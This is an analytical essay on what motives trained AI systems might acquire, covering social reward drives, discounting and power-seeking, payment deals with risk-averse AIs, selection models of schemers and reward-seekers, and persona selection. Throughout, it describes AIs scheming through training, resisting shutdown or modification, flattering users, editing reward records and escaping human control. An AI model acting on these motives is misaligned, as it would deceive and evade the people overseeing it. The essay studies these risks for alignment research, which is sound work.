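To add social instincts to an AI, developers would need to know what those instincts are. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes two reward signals that he thinks are behind much of human niceness. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend feels good and unpleasant to think they feel bad. Approval Reward is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about us. Both signals reverse towards enemies, so we enjoy their suffering and want to pick fights with them. Byrnes thinks an AI can and should do without the reversed versions.

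Approval Reward could produce several motives that look unrelated. Consider a volunteer at a bicycle workshop who admires the older mechanics there:

- She fixes a wheel and its owner is pleased with her, which feels good. She comes to seek credit and avoid blame.
- The regulars are glad to see her whatever she has done that day. That feels good too, and wanting more of it is status-seeking.
- The older mechanics respect people who own up to mistakes, so owning up earns their good opinion. She adopts the norm, and may criticise others who break it.
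- Just imagining the mechanics' reaction gives her a weaker dose of the same reward. She redoes a sloppy repair when nobody else is in the building, and feels proud.

A rival theory is that people ultimately want prestige, and that everything else on this list is a means to it. Byrnes thinks prestige explains a lot but not everything, because people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, who can't affect their reputation. His own theory is still a conjecture, since nobody has identified the brain cells it requires. It also doesn't cover loneliness or the urge to interact with people, which he attributes to separate circuits, so an AI with Approval Reward might want people to think well of it without ever missing them.

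Each reward would be dangerous alone. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Approval Reward counteracts this because it leads to respect for other people's preferences. But an AI with only Approval Reward could flatter people, or alter their brains until they adored it. Byrnes expects that some balance of the two rewards would work, but doesn't know what it is.

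He has other doubts. The AI would need internal concepts of human emotions, which programmers would have to find and label so that the reward function could use them. If the programmers keep correcting the AI's reactions as it learns, it may eventually reach situations where their labels reward the wrong thing. If they stop, its reactions may become outdated as its understanding changes. It might also sympathise with the wrong things, such as teddy bears, and spend resources on their welfare.

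Byrnes currently prefers a plan for an AI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". The AI would enjoy working things out and telling people about them. It would study the dangers of superintelligence and explain the options to humans. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but thinks the others he considers are worse.

### Cannell's alternative

Cannell thinks people learn most of their social motives. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that the human drives for power, knowledge, status and even fun all follow from empowerment. He uses a definition from 2005 by Klyubin and colleagues, which in its simplest form is

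$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the later situation, and $I$ is how many bits of information $S'$ carries about $A$. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

Suppose a toddler can make four different sounds. If a parent reacts to all of them identically, the sounds give the toddler no control over the parent, and the toddler's empowerment is 0 bits. If each sound reliably brings a different response, the toddler's empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. A toddler rewarded for empowerment therefore has a reason to learn what its parents notice, believe and like. In his replies to Byrnes, Cannell says the learning signal that teaches babies to control their limbs rewards control over anything important, whether that is the position of an arm or a belief in a parent's head, and what other people believe is very important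 to a child. Wanting status then comes naturally, because people with status have more influence.

Byrnes replies that a baby can't calculate what will empower it. Even adults often do empowering things without knowing why. Someone with a quick temper may benefit because others learn not to cross them, but they don't get angry in order to build that reputation. Byrnes concludes that evolution supplied many specific drives that together approximate a drive for empowerment. He accepts that people also learn to want useful things, as he learned to like money.

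Byrnes and Cannell disagree mainly about attention and approval. Cannell doesn't think empowerment explains sexual attraction, or empathy, love and altruism, which he thinks depend on innate mechanisms that align people with their families and allies. So both think that caring about others needs something built in, and that an AI could be highly capable without it. Both want to understand these mechanisms well enough to program them. Byrnes guesses that there are about thirty separate social reactions, and suspects that Cannell expects about five.

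Psychologists have a similar dispute about social rules. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Cecilia Heyes challenges the prevailing theory that humans genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing rules, and proposes an account that gives cultural evolution a larger role.

Byrnes points out that some people care far more about status than others, and believes that this depends partly on their genes. That would be odd if everyone simply learned that status is useful. Cannell answers that genes might set the balance between curiosity and empowerment, which would affect how much status a person learns to want. Heritability alone can't decide between their theories if both allow for it.

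A more decisive finding would be a group of cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem that responds specifically to approval, and that changes how much people want approval when researchers stimulate the cells. Byrnes knows of no such finding for the feeling of high status. It would also help to know whether people keep wanting approval after it stops bringing them influence. With enough experience of this, the wish should fade if people learned it because approval gave them control, but last if approval is rewarding in itself.

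Even if evolution gave people a drive for approval, an AI might not need one, because it could learn to seek approval when rewarded for empowerment alone. Researchers could test this by training agents from scratch on curiosity and empowerment, among other agents whose good opinion usually brings influence. If the trained agents competed for standing, Cannell would be right that these rewards are sufficient, whatever is true of human babies. The researchers could then change the environment so that standing no longer brought influence. Agents that had sought standing only for influence should lose interest once they learned this.

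A superintelligence might have much more direct ways to get what it wants than being liked. Cannell's theory explains why a developing AI might become charming, but it gives little reason to expect that the AI would still want human approval once it could control its surroundings without that approval.

### When kindness stops paying

An agent that treats people well out of self-interest can be hard to tell from one that values kindness. Cannell says a selfish AI seeks power for itself and an altruistic one seeks it for others, but both have reasons to acquire knowledge, resources and a good reputation first. He concludes that we won't be able to tell them apart by their words and deeds alone.

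They differ in what would make them stop. Suppose an agent gains $g$ by telling a lie and loses $L$ if people catch it, which happens with probability $c$. If it is honest only because honesty pays, it tells the truth when

$$cL > g$$

An agent that gains $g = 2$ by lying and loses $L = 100$ if caught will tell the truth when its chance $c$ of being caught is 5%, because the expected loss is 5. At 1% the expected loss falls to 1, and it lies. An agent that also values honesty, by an amount $v$, tells the truth when $cL + v > g$. If $v$ is 3, it will tell the truth even with no chance of being caught. But it would then still lie for a gain of 10, so valuing honesty doesn't guarantee that an agent will always be honest.

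Much human decency may depend on some chance of getting caught, and a superintelligence could make that chance negligible. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether niceness based on Approval Reward would survive this. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which suggests that such niceness would not survive. But he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right. He takes this as a sign that he cares about being honest, not just about what others think.

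One man's introspection is weak evidence about people in general, let alone about an AI. Byrnes thinks some virtues could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the agent acquires them in the right way. An AI that values honesty because certain people approve of it might learn only to seem honest, since that earns the same approval and is easier to learn. He has more hope for an AI that dislikes being confused, loves understanding things, and comes to take pride in explaining them truthfully. He admits that this route is convoluted and that he doesn't fully understand how it works in people.

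Even an AI that cared about people might care about the wrong part of their lives. Cannell proposes an AI that seeks to empower humans, because having more options helps people achieve almost anything they want. Byrnes objects that people want options so that they can use them. An AI that only wanted people to have as many options as possible might prefer that they never used them for friendship or beauty, and might change people so that they no longer wished to. Cannell replies that the AI could aim to empower people by a certain date, such as 2048, and not care what they did with their power afterwards. Byrnes agrees that this would avoid that particular problem.

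On the bicycle forum, the agent's motive would become clearer if it no longer needed anything from the riders, because it got all its data from sensors and no moderator could remove it. If it had been helpful only to get information or access, it would have no reason to answer the woman with the soft brakes. If it wanted approval, it would answer, but might tell her what she hoped to hear. If it cared whether she got home safely, it would warn her, unless it had found a better way to keep her from crashing.

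## What a mix of short-term and long-term rewards does to an agent

On the bicycle forum, a flattering reply can win approval within minutes. Good advice may earn more, but only weeks later, once the repair has held up. Even an agent that wants only approval has to weigh the two, and its discount factor determines how much the later approval counts.

If an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ expects a reward $r_t$ at each future step $t$, the value of its situation is its expected discounted return:

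$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This is the agent's effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead it looks. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100. The weight on rewards declines gradually, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. At 0.9, a reward 10 steps away counts for 35% of its full value, and one 50 steps away counts for half a percent. At 0.99, the reward 50 steps away keeps 61%.

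### Why a mixed agent changes its mind

Suppose an agent weights a reward at step $t$ by $\tfrac12(0.9^t + 0.99^t)$, the average of a short-term and a long-term discount. It can have 1 point at some step, or 2 points 20 steps later.

| Weight on a reward $t$ steps away | 1 point now | 2 points in 20 steps | 1 point in 50 steps | 2 points in 70 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^t$ | 1 | 0.24 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
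| $0.99^t$ | 1 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

When the first reward is available now, the mixed agent takes it, because it values that reward at 1 and the larger, later one at 0.94. When both rewards are 50 steps further off, it plans to wait for the larger one, because it values that one at 0.50 and the first at 0.31. If nothing holds it to the plan, it will switch to the first reward when that reward is one step away.

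An agent with a single discount factor never changes its preference this way, because moving both rewards 50 steps away shrinks them by the same proportion. The impatient agent always takes the 1 point, and the patient agent always waits. In the mixed agent, the impatient half has a lot of influence over what to do now but almost none over what to do in 50 steps. The mixed agent therefore plans to wait, then takes the 1 point once it is available. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to make the smaller reward unavailable, and with the rewards 50 steps away, it would give up to 0.19 points to do so.

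People reverse their preferences in a similar way. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a stranger who offers you $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million now, but many of them would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366. Psychologists often describe this with a hyperbolic discount, $1/(1+kt)$, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If $k$ is 0.2 per day, tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth only about $917,000 today, but a year from now one more day barely changes the discount.

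This can be rational. A discount factor can stand for the chance of surviving each step to collect the reward, and Sozou showed in 1998 that an agent unsure how dangerous its world is should discount non-exponentially. The mixed agent's weights are right for an agent that thinks there is a 50% chance that each step carries a 10% risk of losing everything, and a 50% chance that the risk is 1%.

But this justifies the plan to wait, not the later change of mind. An agent that has survived 50 steps should be 99% confident that it is in the safer world, because it would probably not have lasted that long in the dangerous one. In the safer world, waiting 20 steps for 2 points is worthwhile. The agent changes its mind only if it starts again with the same average each time it chooses.

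### Learners with several horizons

Fedus and colleagues built a reinforcement learner that estimated the value of each action under many discount factors at once, then combined the estimates to approximate hyperbolic discounting. They tested it in a small world where longer paths led to larger rewards but exposed the agent to an uncertain risk for longer. They also found, to their surprise, that learning several horizons often improved a strong Atari-playing agent called Rainbow, whether or not it discounted hyperbolically. Burda and colleagues had already used one discount factor for a game's own rewards and another for intrinsic rewards. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, the first program to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in an Atari collection, learned a family of policies with different horizons and amounts of exploration, and learned when to use each.

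Several horizons help partly because a single value mixes up a reward's size with its delay. At a discount factor of 0.9, 1 point in 10 steps and 2.87 points in 20 steps are both worth 0.35. An agent that also values them at 0.99 gets 0.90 and 2.35, so it can tell them apart.

The brain may do the same. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, recorded 50 dopamine neurons in eight mice. Many researchers think these neurons signal the difference between expected and actual reward. The mice smelled one of four odours, each followed by water after its own delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. The neurons responded less to odours that meant a longer wait, but the size of this drop varied between neurons. One had a discount factor of 0.72 per second and another 0.34, so water 3.75 seconds away kept 29% of its value for the first and under 2%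 for the second. From the neurons' combined responses, the researchers could work out when the mouse expected the water.

A neuron's discount factor in this task correlated with its discount factor in a second task, which suggests that the discount factor is a property of the neuron itself. An exponential discount also fit individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. We would expect this if hyperbolic impatience comes from combining many exponential discounts, as it does in Fedus and colleagues' learner.

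A separate team also investigated whether different dopamine neurons respond to different features of future rewards (Champalimaud Foundation, 2025). Naoshige Uchida, a senior member of Masset's team, told Harvard MCB, his department's news service, that the two groups "arrived at the same main conclusions". *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, different regions of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, use different time horizons for reward.

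In Masset and colleagues' model, the several values give the animal richer information about future rewards, and another process uses that information to choose actions. The findings therefore don't show that a mouse has competing patient and impatient selves. An AI could likewise learn with many horizons and still act on a single one.

### How far ahead the learned goals reach

The discount factor sets how much credit an action gets during training for rewards that come later. An agent trained with a low discount factor can still develop goals that reach further ahead, so designers can't rely on a low setting to keep it harmlessly short-sighted. Designers often choose the discount factor for practical reasons anyway. Fedus and colleagues point out that its size affects how stable learning is, and that some researchers tune it like any other setting.

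Suppose the bicycle agent trains with a discount factor of 0.9 on threads that last at most ten steps. It might come to want the rider in each thread to be satisfied, or it might come to want fewer broken bicycles in the world, with no particular date in mind. If it can only answer the current thread in training, both goals earn the same reward. They lead to different behavior only when the agent gets a chance to do something with effects years later.

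Something similar may be true of people. A neuron that discounts at 0.72 per second gives practically no weight to a reward one minute away. Even if human dopamine neurons discount as steeply as those of mice, people still plan for their grandchildren. The thought of a distant outcome can be rewarding now, and that may be enough for someone to start working towards it.

Byrnes gives a more detailed account for brain-like AI in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). An agent considering a plan has to use a learned estimate of how good the plan is, because the reward comes only after it acts. Training keeps pulling the estimate towards the actual rewards, but the estimate can be badly wrong about a plan unlike anything the agent has tried.

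If the agent never stops learning, it corrects most of these mistakes by trying the plan, getting less reward than it expected, and revising its estimate. Byrnes names two exceptions. The first is irreversible actions, such as editing the reward function or sending a copy of itself elsewhere, where the correction comes too late. The second is that the agent may deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes says he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. An agent that had picked up a long-term goal by accident could protect it in the same way. If developers stop updating a model after training, nothing corrects the estimate.

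### Why the distant future makes power useful

The reach of an agent's goals matters because power usually takes time to acquire. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step. It could instead spend 20 steps gathering resources, earning nothing, and then earn 3 points per step from then on. This is worthwhile when

$$\gamma^{20} \times \frac{3}{1-\gamma} > \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which simplifies to $3\gamma^{20} > 1$. At a discount factor of 0.9 the left side is 0.36, so the agent keeps earning its 1 point. At 0.99 it is 2.45, so the agent goes for the resources. The agent changes its answer at a discount factor of about 0.947.

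The discount factor also affects how much an agent would give up to survive. An agent that earns 1 point per step would give up as much as 10 points to avoid being switched off if its discount factor is 0.9, and as much as 100 if it is 0.99. This adds discounting to the argument for instrumental convergence. The agent with the lower discount factor still has some reason to survive. It would also triple its reward per step if it could do so in two steps, since the higher rewards would be worth $3 \times 0.9^2 = 2.43$ times its current ones after discounting. A fast AI might be able to do a lot within a short horizon.

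An agent with long-term goals, like the AI that wanted titanium cubes, also has a reason to resist being changed, because it has to keep caring about a distant goal to reach it.

Byrnes thinks an AI needs some goals about the distant future to be good at anything ambitious, but he argues in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) that it can also care about other things, including what happens along the way. In a well-known example he discusses, a restaurant customer repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. The customer is wasting money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

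### Goals that are only partly long-term

Byrnes sketches an AI that wants paperclips but lets people switch it off. It scores each plan separately on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. The word "remain" is essential because an AI that only wanted humans to end up in control could lock them up, take over the world and hand it back later.

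How the AI combines the scores also matters. Suppose seizing the world's factories scores 10 for paperclips and 0 for human control, while asking permission to build one scores 4 and 9. The AI asks permission, because that plan averages 6.5 and seizing the factories averages 5. But if the paperclip score has no ceiling and seizing the factories scores 100, its average rises to 50, and the AI seizes them despite the 0 for control. A simple average is safe only if the long-term score has a limit, or if the AI rejects any plan that scores too low on control.

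Byrnes's best evidence that an agent with such a mixture can be capable is that people have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines. He concedes that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them than one with mixed preferences. He also admits that nobody knows how to give an AI a reliable concept of humans remaining in control, especially in situations unlike any it has learned from.

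The long-term part might come to dominate anyway, and *Foom & Doom 2* considers three ways this could happen.

- AIs that care only about outcomes might outcompete the rest. Byrnes expects one superintelligence to get far enough ahead to stop any rival from appearing, and thinks it could do this without caring only about outcomes. If several AIs stay roughly level, his answer doesn't help much.
- Training might favour AIs that pursue reward single-mindedly, since those would score highest. Byrnes considers this a real danger when the reward depends only on what the AI visibly does. He hopes that rewards that also depend on what it is thinking could avoid the problem, but nobody has worked out how to design them.
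- An AI that reflects on its own goals might let the long-term ones crowd out the others. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong. People who make the argument tend to picture the other preferences as rules that the AI grudgingly obeys while it looks for loopholes, but someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts their full intelligence into being one.

A commenter on Byrnes's post gives a better version of the last argument. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build successors that want this too, but an AI that merely dislikes committing murder itself has no such reason to pass on its dislike. The commenter compares this dislike to disgust at picking up insects, which you can avoid by getting someone else to pick them up.

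The agent with mixed discount factors shows how this could happen. Its patient half has about 99% of the influence over anything 50 steps away. If the agent could rewrite itself, it would choose to be patient from then on, and the mixture would disappear. Byrnes's paperclip AI avoids this only if its preference for humans to stay in control also covers the future, including what its successors do. Byrnes intends it to, since a plan to build an uncontrollable successor would score terribly on control. But the preference then has to cover much more than how the AI behaves today.

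### Limiting what there is to gain

Another approach leaves the AI's horizon alone and reduces how much it could gain by taking over. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Their example is an AI whose utility from wealth $w$, in dollars, is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

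The agent's utility never exceeds 1, no matter how rich it gets. It prefers a guaranteed $40, which has a utility of 0.33, to a 50% chance of $100, which has an expected utility of 0.32.

Suppose this AI secretly wants something its developers didn't intend, and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Rebelling is worth 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it $x$ for cooperating, it will cooperate when

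$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which requires about $394. Spread over time, that is roughly 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

Thornley and MacAskill would also encourage honest work on problems where people can't yet judge the answer, by promising to pay the AI once they can. If that takes five years and the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, the $394 rises to about $633. They warn against making the AI too risk-averse, because an extremely cautious AI would rather steal $10 it was almost sure to get away with than wait for a larger payment that might never come.

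The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. No sum will buy the cooperation of an AI that is nearly certain to win. Thornley and MacAskill accept this and want to make deals with earlier, less powerful AIs, which could help make later ones safe.

In an online discussion of the proposal, Byrnes doubts that payment would motivate AIs for long, because it works only while people control what an AI can get. An AI with a hundred copies on a hundred servers, each with its own untraceable income, would have no special interest in an offer of $500. Preventing this would mean giving up the enormous profits from letting AIs run businesses by themselves.

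He also sees a dilemma in using such an AI for advice on how to stop other dangerous AIs. If people carry out only the plans they understand and like, the AI does better by offering an appealing plan than a good one. If they approve whatever it suggests, it can escape whenever it wants, at no risk. And an AI that fears being destroyed by a rival might decide it is safer to escape and deal with the rival itself.

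A defender of the proposal replied that a risk-averse AI would be content with a large reduction in the danger and wouldn't gamble on a takeover to remove the rest. That holds as long as a takeover is a gamble, but Byrnes argues that an AI no longer has to gamble once people trust it to act alone, and that people will want to trust it because it is most useful when it acts alone.

### Approval now or influence later

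In the case of the woman with the soft brakes, suppose a reassuring reply earns the agent 1 point of approval now, and an honest warning earns 2 points 20 steps later, when a mechanic confirms the fault. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 reassures her, and one with 0.99 warns her. The mixed agent plans to be honest in threads that haven't started yet, but reassures her once she is waiting for an answer. Its operator could get better replies by letting it choose its posting rules in advance and then holding it to them.

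Patience makes this agent more honest, but it also gives the agent more reason to seek influence. If 20 steps of unrewarded work would get it a moderator's role that tripled its approval from then on, the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would do the work and the agent with 0.9 wouldn't. Once it was a moderator, it could earn approval by removing critics or by gradually changing what the members count as good advice. An AI that wants approval now can get it through flattery, so Byrnes's worry that an AI might alter people's brains to win their approval applies mainly to patient AIs.

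Letting the mixed agent choose its rules in advance doesn't solve this problem, because its patient half would choose them, and that half also wants to be a moderator.

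## Arguments about how human its motives would be

A designer can set an agent's rewards and discount factor without knowing what the agent will come to want. Developers of language models have this problem because they reward behaviour and have to guess at the motives behind it. If training tends to produce motives like ours, an advanced AI might be curious and sociable in much the way people are. Otherwise, the friendly questions that today's assistants ask are poor evidence of what a more powerful AI would want.

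### Motives that get themselves selected

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model predicts an AI's motives by treating training as a selection process. For each motive, they ask what it would make an AI do, and whether that behaviour would lead training to strengthen the motive. They trace a chain of causes from the AI's actions, through test results and raters' scores, to the reward. The chain continues to what the AI does after its developer deploys it, which may affect the world for years.

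In this model, three types of motive do as well in training as any motive can. They aim at different parts of the chain:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something very close to selection, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that selection makes possible. An AI that wants a huge number of paperclips in the distant future will behave well in training, because it can't make them unless someone puts it to use.
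- Mixtures combine narrower motives that aim at causes of reward. An AI might want to pass tests when it writes code and to please people when it chats, without any goal that covers both.

How much training strengthens a motive can also depend on what the AI is able to do. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the file where its developer logs rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training will strengthen the motive. But if it can edit the file without changing the reward that training uses, it will do that instead, and training won't strengthen the motive.

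Consider an assistant in training to answer questions about bicycles. Advice that works earns 1 point, and a rater who likes warmth and signs of interest adds up to 1 more. A correct but curt reply earns 1.2 in total, and a flattering wrong one earns 0.9. A reply that is correct, sounds pleased to help and asks where the rider is going earns 1.8. Several very different assistants would learn to write that reply:

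- One likes hearing about people's rides and wants them to go well.
- One wants high scores and has noticed what the rater likes.
- One wants to get through training so that it can later work on a project of its own.
- One has only habits, such as fixing the fault, sounding pleased and ending with a question.

All four assistants look equally curious and sociable to the rater, but they might behave very differently once the ratings stop. The one that likes hearing about rides would still want to know where people were going, and the one with a project of its own would look for ways to pursue it. Mallen and Shlegeris think a score-seeker might carry on as before, in case it was still in training.

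The rater will also make mistakes. Suppose that in one thread in ten the rater can't check the advice, and scores a reassuring answer 1.9 in total and an honest, doubtful one 1.5. The score-seeker reassures people in those threads and averages $0.9 \times 1.8 + 0.1 \times 1.9 = 1.81$ overall. The assistant that cares about riders answers honestly and averages 1.77, so training slightly favours the score-seeker. Mallen and Shlegeris make the general point that when the reward is flawed, training favours some other motive over the one the developer intended.

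A gap of 0.04 might not decide the outcome, because training rarely produces optimal behaviour. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some cheats that would have increased their reward. The outcome therefore also depends on what a network was likely to learn anyway, which Mallen and Shlegeris call its implicit prior. An assistant that has picked up a friendly motive from human text might keep it even if another motive would score slightly higher.

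Other parts of the prior favour different motives. A network may need fewer parameters to represent one general motive than many specialised ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures. There are far more long-term goals that lead to scheming than ways to be a fitness-seeker, which favours schemers. One reader objects that such counting proves nothing without an account of how neural networks learn. Speed favours fitness-seekers, because they don't have to work out, as schemers do, why good behaviour serves a long-term goal. A schemer that does nothing in training but earn reward may also eventually come to want reward for its own sake.

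Mallen later added that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main cause of an AI's motives. An AI that thinks about what it wants, or trades ideas with other AIs through a shared memory, could change its goals in ways that reward did not select for. Mallen compares this to human culture, which explains a great deal of what people want today. The bicycle assistant might decide on reflection that asking about rides is a pointless habit or that it is the best part of the job, and the model gives little help in predicting which.

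### Characters learned from human text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a more specific reason to expect motives that look human. They develop the idea that a language model acquires many personas in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On their account, the Assistant is something like a character in a story the model is writing, and the best way to predict what an AI assistant will do is to ask what that character would do.

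Their formal statement treats post-training as weighing evidence. Each training example shows the Assistant giving some reply. Characters who would likely have given that reply gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose the model starts out 90% confident that the Assistant is a conscientious mechanic and 10% confident that it is a pushy salesman. A training example then shows the Assistant recommending a part that the rider doesn't need. If the salesman would do this 80% of the time and the mechanic 10% of the time, the probability of the salesman rises to

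$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.47$$

A second such example raises the probability to 88%. The Assistant may then do other things that pushy salesmen do, such as pretending to be interested in the rider's children, although nobody trained it to. But if the rider had asked it to imitate a pushy salesman, both characters would have been about equally likely to do so, and the probability would have stayed near 10%.

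Experiments have produced both effects. Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. When researchers changed the training prompts to request insecure code, the model learned to write it without becoming malicious in general. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States had 38 states. If training strengthened only the behaviour it rewarded, it should not have caused these wider changes.

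Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls this kind of spreading malice is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activity of several models that tracks how closely the current character resembles the Assistant. Before post-training, the same direction represented helpful, professional human types. This evidence may be lopsided, because researchers may find it easier to interpret what a model kept from pretraining than what it learned afterwards.

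Some assistants behave in human ways that developers had no obvious reason to reward in training. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and seems to reason worse when it does. These cases are more informative than an assistant's friendliness, because developers train for friendliness. In its summary of the theory, Anthropic describes human-like behaviour as the default and says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

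An assistant that mentions its blazer doesn't necessarily want a blazer, so these mistakes are better evidence about where its manner comes from than about its motives. A coin-flip experiment bears more directly on motives. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promised to assign a pleasant probability problem if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. The text stopped during the user's turn, just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 variants, the pretrained model behind it typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

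So the Assistant's preferences influenced text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Those preferences may have spread to the other characters, or the whole system may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment shows which happened.

They are also unsure whether the theory will hold under much heavier reinforcement learning. Programs that started from random settings have learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character. With enough reinforcement learning, a language model might develop such behaviour alongside its characters or in place of them.

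But a network that can already imitate goal-directed people may simply adapt that ability to produce goal-directed behaviour, because doing so is easy. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into arms and wings. Experiments on whether post-training teaches anything fundamentally new have given mixed results. Language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities. Developers expanded post-training greatly during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that the theory became a worse guide to how assistants behave, though this is their impression rather than a measurement and covers only one year.

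Motives might also arise from how a model chooses between characters. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to keep users engaged, and the model learns to drop any character that bores the user and try another. The system as a whole would act as though it wanted to hold people's attention, and could appear to crave company, even if none of its characters did.

### The case for alien motives

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce motives much stranger than those of any fictional character. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the supplement to their book, they say that the developers of modern AI act more like natural selection than like engineers. Developers adjust a network until it produces the behaviour they want, without knowing what inside it causes that behaviour.

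Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but most people don't pursue that goal. They want sex and sweet food, which used to help them leave descendants. Once people invented condoms and ice cream, they could satisfy those wants without that result. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to depart from its training in a similar way once it can do new things. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that an AI that mostly does what you want in training might not do what you want at all if it became smarter.

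The bicycle assistant could go wrong by coming to want a certain pattern of grateful text, because its rater scores replies higher when the rider responds warmly. While riders are its only source of that text, it is kind to them. Once it can write programs, it can build one that produces the text a million times a second, and it no longer needs the riders. This motive would be related to sociability but alien, and the assistant might be an excellent judge of human feelings throughout.

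The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the full argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). On this argument, training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives, and the world those drives favour most is one that people would consider almost worthless. A superintelligence could take over and create that world, so it would. The authors' page on Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario, says that an AI would prefer a world without us even if its preferences differed only slightly from those anyone intended.

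Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but uncertain. Natural selection couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns what people mean by helpfulness and honesty before anyone starts rewarding it, so training can give it motives that involve those concepts. An AI can understand a concept without caring about it, as Byrnes's sociopaths understood honour, but its motives are more likely to involve a concept it already has than one it lacks.

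*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. A dog breeder can watch how the puppies behave, notice a bad temper and choose different parents. Developers can likewise test an AI in unfamiliar situations and change its training, while natural selection involved no such checks. That makes the outcome less accidental, although a breeder sees only how the dogs behave while the breeder is there.

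The good behaviour of today's assistants has had little effect on this dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it weak evidence, because developers trained these systems to imitate people and seem friendly. Carlsmith thinks this treats the evidence unevenly. He argues that if the erratic "Sydney" character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot was evidence that aligning AI is hard, the scarcity of similar cases since then should count as evidence that it is easier. He also noted in 2025 that when AIs had deceived people or resisted being switched off, they had done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or protecting a value they had been taught. He had not seen an AI decide to take over because it wanted an alien world.

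Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they never expected such a decision from systems this weak. That reply is consistent, but it means their view and the persona selection model predict much the same behaviour from current assistants. The two would be easier to tell apart if Yudkowsky and Soares said how capable an AI must be before its strange drives show.

### Whether an AI would have drives at all

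Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about advanced AI, thinks both sides are too quick to imagine it as something like an animal. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he argued that people had based their picture of advanced AI on actors like themselves when there was little real AI to look at. He gives a fuller account in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), an essay he later renamed *The Resource Frame*.

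Every animal descends from ancestors that looked after themselves well enough to reproduce, each with one body, one point of view and one course of action at a time. Developers, by contrast, select AI systems for how well they perform tasks. Any team can also copy a good design from another, whereas bats could never copy the wings of birds. Drexler therefore expects what he calls responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role.

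His objection also applies to less obvious ways of treating a machine as a person. Many arguments about instrumental convergence are based on the rational agent of economics and decision theory, which began as an idealised human decision-maker. Someone who avoids attributing human feelings to an AI may still assume that it is a single lasting individual with one set of goals.

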